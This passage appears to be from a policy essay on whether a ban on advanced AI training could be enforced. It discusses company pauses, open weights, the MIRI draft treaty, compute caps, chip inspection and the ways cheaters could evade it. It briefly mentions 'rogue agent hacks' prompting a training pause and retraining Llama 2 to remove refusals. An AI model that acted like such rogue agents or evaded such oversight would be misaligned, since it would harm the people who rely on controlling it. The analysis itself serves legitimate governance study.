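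Anthropic also slowed down. A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, it had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Two weeks after the announcement, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). At the end of November, it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Companies can evidently stop for a few weeks, at least when a main competitor is doing the same, but we can infer little from this about whether they could stop for a year.

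### A few weeks compared with a lasting ban

Italy's block and the June order took away models that people were already using, which neither of the September bills aims to do. The block and the order are better evidence about a ban on use than about a ban on training. OpenAI's pauses look more like a ban on training, but the company chose when to start and end them.

The harm from a short block is also a poor guide to the harm from a long one. Programmers who lost two days finding a way round Italy's block would not have kept losing two days every week. But four weeks is too short for anyone to notice the lack of a medicine or a program that researchers would have developed with a better model. Italians had also had ChatGPT for only four months before the block. Companies have since built language models into much of their software, so switching the models off suddenly would probably do more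 damage now.

Italians could get around their country's block on ChatGPT by making their computers appear to be in another country, because the service was still running everywhere else. This suggests that a country acting alone will find it hard to keep its citizens away from a foreign chatbot. This method doesn't threaten a worldwide ban on training, because it gives people access to an existing model but doesn't help them train a new one.

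None of these restrictions can show whether a lasting ban would prevent a catastrophe, because they were too short and the models involved were probably too weak to cause one.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If Anthropic had published Fable's parameters (also called weights), the order of 12 June would have come too late. Llama 3.1's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and fit on an ordinary portable drive. A publisher of weights has no list of the copies and can't switch them off or repair a dangerous flaw found later.

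In 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it had approved, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. Once a model's weights are public, people can sometimes remove its safeguards too. For less than $200, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) retrained a version of Llama 2 to answer requests that Meta had trained it to refuse.

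OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Sam Altman explained that nobody can recall weights once they are released, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. The company released the model that August.

Permanence benefits users because no company can raise the price of a model they have already downloaded, and no government can cut them off from it overnight, as happened to Fable's customers. Researchers can also examine an open-weight model in ways that a company selling access rarely allows. A published model doesn't become more capable on its own, although people can train it further or give it better tools.

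In January 2025, the Garante ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the Garante couldn't stop Italians from using DeepSeek's best model, because the company had already published its weights. Italians could still download them and run a smaller version on a laptop. A ban on superintelligence would face the same problem if somebody had already published the weights of a superintelligent model.

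## Could a ban on advanced AI be enforced across countries?

A country can ban advanced AI at home, but companies elsewhere would keep developing it, so a lasting halt would need an agreement between governments. The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote it as a goal for governments to reach in stages, because neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to sign it. They call the numbers in it best guesses that need more study.

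### What the agreement would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries through an executive council, which could later admit other countries. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill, and Meta used 38 times the proposed limit to train Llama 3.1. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run started. Smaller runs would need no permission.

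People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A technical body under the council could exempt projects it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

Governments would enforce the limits by tracking the chips. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a declared, monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Running non-stop, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so anyone using a cluster small enough to stay legally unregistered could break the ban only slowly.

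Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They also accept that governments could abuse the controls, though they think the present race is more likely to lead to tyranny than the controls are. The restrictions might last for decades, until alignment researchers had a years-long record of success.

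### Could inspectors find the chips and check their use?

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For sites that small, the agreement would depend on each country's police and sales records.

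New chips are easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. But China is building its own supply chain, and Taiwan could not easily join a treaty alongside China. The draft suggests a separate arrangement for Taiwan, like the one that lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants.

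Inspectors would also have to make sure that people used registered chips only to run existing models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors rerun samples of the work. The data centre then has to show that it has too few unaccounted-for chip-hours for a forbidden training run.

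With a limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, those records would have to be extremely accurate. At the speed the draft assumes, a run of that size would use less than three hours of computing time at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or about 0.03% of its yearly capacity.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a trained model for users mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. But 128 H100s could reach the draft's limit on their own in about three months, so inspectors would need smaller groups or a second check.

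Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even soon, if they were determined enough. Most of the technical methods still need years of development, but inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do without them.

The draft is weakest if one of the two leading countries cheats. A member could request a surprise inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval must be unanimous, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Baruch wanted to rule out this kind of veto in 1946. If one country blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum by members.

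If a country continued forbidden work, the others would normally start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips, and members would promise not to retaliate. They could take the same steps against countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so neither country could threaten the other very convincingly. Together they could probably restrain smaller countries, but the agreement would last only as long as both wanted it to.

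### Why a fixed cap weakens

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the speed of algorithmic progress. They used 1,324 test results from 179 models to put all the models on a single scale of ability, C. They then assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

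Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of three. The table shows how much compute developers would have needed at the start of the cap to match a run of 10²⁴ operations in later years.

| Years after the cap begins | If methods improve threefold a year | If methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

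Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If a cap of 10²⁴ operations had begun then, and training efficiency had improved sixfold a year, developers could have legally trained an equally good model after about nine months. At that rate, matching R1 would take only about 1.3 × 10²³ operations by December 2026, so the same cap beginning now would allow models better than R1 from the first day.

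Current models are also closer to the cap than many people assumed. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many of them with far fewer. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer that obeyed the cap could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations after about two and a half years.

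*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user pointed out that the strongest Claude models may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because k differs between the Llama families. Progress may also have sped up since they collected their data. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR investigated Anthropic and found that abilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

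Governments could lower the cap every year to compensate, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, but inspectors would then have to track smaller and smaller clusters. After three years of sixfold gains, the cap would have to fall to about 4.6 × 10²¹ operations to hold ability constant, a total that sixteen H100s could reach in less than four days. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

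Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

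A limit on loss could stop a weaker model before a stronger one. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of ability, compared with 149 for o3. Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models and auditors inside the companies. Companies that want to cooperate could run these checks fairly easily, but rival governments would find it harder to agree on a test score than on a count of operations.

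### Limiting research

Because better methods would make any fixed cap ineffective, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover work on making general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, training them across scattered sites, and designing better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish any of this work that the technical body prohibited outright. Narrow research, for instance on medical uses, could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

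Restrictions on AI research are also hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. It cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would let anyone own twice that much without registering it, so counting chips would miss a lot of forbidden research.

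Small experiments are often misleading, though, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one. A secret research group would eventually want a big cluster, and inspectors could review the code on registered clusters for unfamiliar methods. Scher considers these code reviews one of the most useful checks, along with whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and automated reviews of companies' code. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, because inspectors wouldn't be reviewing the code there.

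Making the research illegal might achieve more than any inspection. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, and most would presumably change fields rather than risk prison. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a sixfold yearly gain would shrink to between 2 and 20% a year. At 20%, the cap would weaken about as much in ten years as it otherwise would in one.

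That guess is about people, but AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says that Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The threat of prison doesn't deter a model, and somebody with a copy of a capable one would need only chips to continue the research in secret.

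This also undermines the draft's promise to leave existing models in use. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not clear that existing models could do much to advance work towards superintelligence. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control the running of models as well as their training. Today's models may already have reached that point, in which case inspectors would need to know what people were asking them to do.

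Many scientists would object to these limits even if they worked. Scher's list includes approval of research plans, review before publication, monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure offices that ban personal phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression and the "suppression of legitimate research". Officials could also stop useful work by mistake. The same improvement in training might help a model that designs medicines and one that writes software, and the draft would allow the first use but forbid the second.

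The United States has kept nuclear weapons designs secret by law since 1946, a precedent that supporters of a ban can cite. But that secrecy covers a narrow subject, whereas people use machine learning throughout science. It is also unclear whether such secrecy is constitutional when private citizens work out the information for themselves. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Daniel Bernstein later won court rulings against export controls on encryption code, so a ban on publishing algorithms would certainly face a challenge in American courts.

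The objection is strong, but it doesn't show that a cap on compute could work without limits on research. Anyone who rejects those limits should expect a cap to delay advanced AI by a few years rather than decades.

### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China and the United States both paused but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for matching the best existing models. Nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence.

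Opponents of a ban often argue that stopping would give the technology to a worse government. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". But he also thinks an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. By that standard, six months is too short, but an agreement that bound only China and the United States might still give researchers enough time to be worthwhile.

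In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments both rejected pacing, or slowing AI development, which is a much milder idea than a ban. President Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Beijing called the proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

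China's reaction is weak evidence about how it would respond to a treaty between equals, because Amodei's plan was meant to keep China behind. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he wanted the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported restrictions on sending advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by the newsletter writer Alberto, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

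The MIRI draft would give China the same veto as the United States and let it keep and buy chips under inspection. China might still refuse, but it would have to be for a different reason. Trump's objection would be harder to answer, because the draft would end the American lead.

The main reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that nobody benefits from a superintelligence that kills everyone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a slightly better model would bring military domination, because factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

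This reply will persuade only governments that expect to lose control of a superintelligence. Other governments would be tempted to cheat. Even a government that feared superintelligence would gain little by stopping alone if it expected its rival to build one anyway, so the reply is a much better argument for a joint halt than for a halt by the United States alone.

### Would a pause store up chips for a later jump?

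Some people worry that a pause would make the eventual danger worse. If a law stopped companies from training large models but they kept buying chips and improving their methods, they could use all of it in one enormous training run when the pause ended. Suppose the number of chips doubled each year and better methods made each chip six times as effective each year. After three years, the combined effect would equal roughly 1,700 times the original compute (8 × 216).

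Without a pause, developers might have reached the same level in those three years, but they would have done so through a series of models, each only somewhat stronger than the last, and people could have learned from the failures of the weaker ones. After a pause, the first new model might be far beyond anything anybody had tested.

This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training. The draft deals with much of it by also restricting research, since better methods account for most of the 1,700-fold jump. The draft forbids research on better chips too, and the council could limit chip production to replacements and modest growth. AI chips usually last only a few years, so the stock would not grow much under such a limit. Once the danger had passed, governments could raise the cap in steps instead of removing it at once.

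A country that broke the agreement could act quickly with the chips it already had. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. That might not produce a superintelligence, but it would leave other governments very little time to respond. A country leaving legally would first have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

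Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer in this respect, because a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use, and they think monitoring can work. They mention less drastic options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would make a sudden breakout harder, but each government would give its main rival the power to shut down computers that its own businesses and hospitals might depend on.
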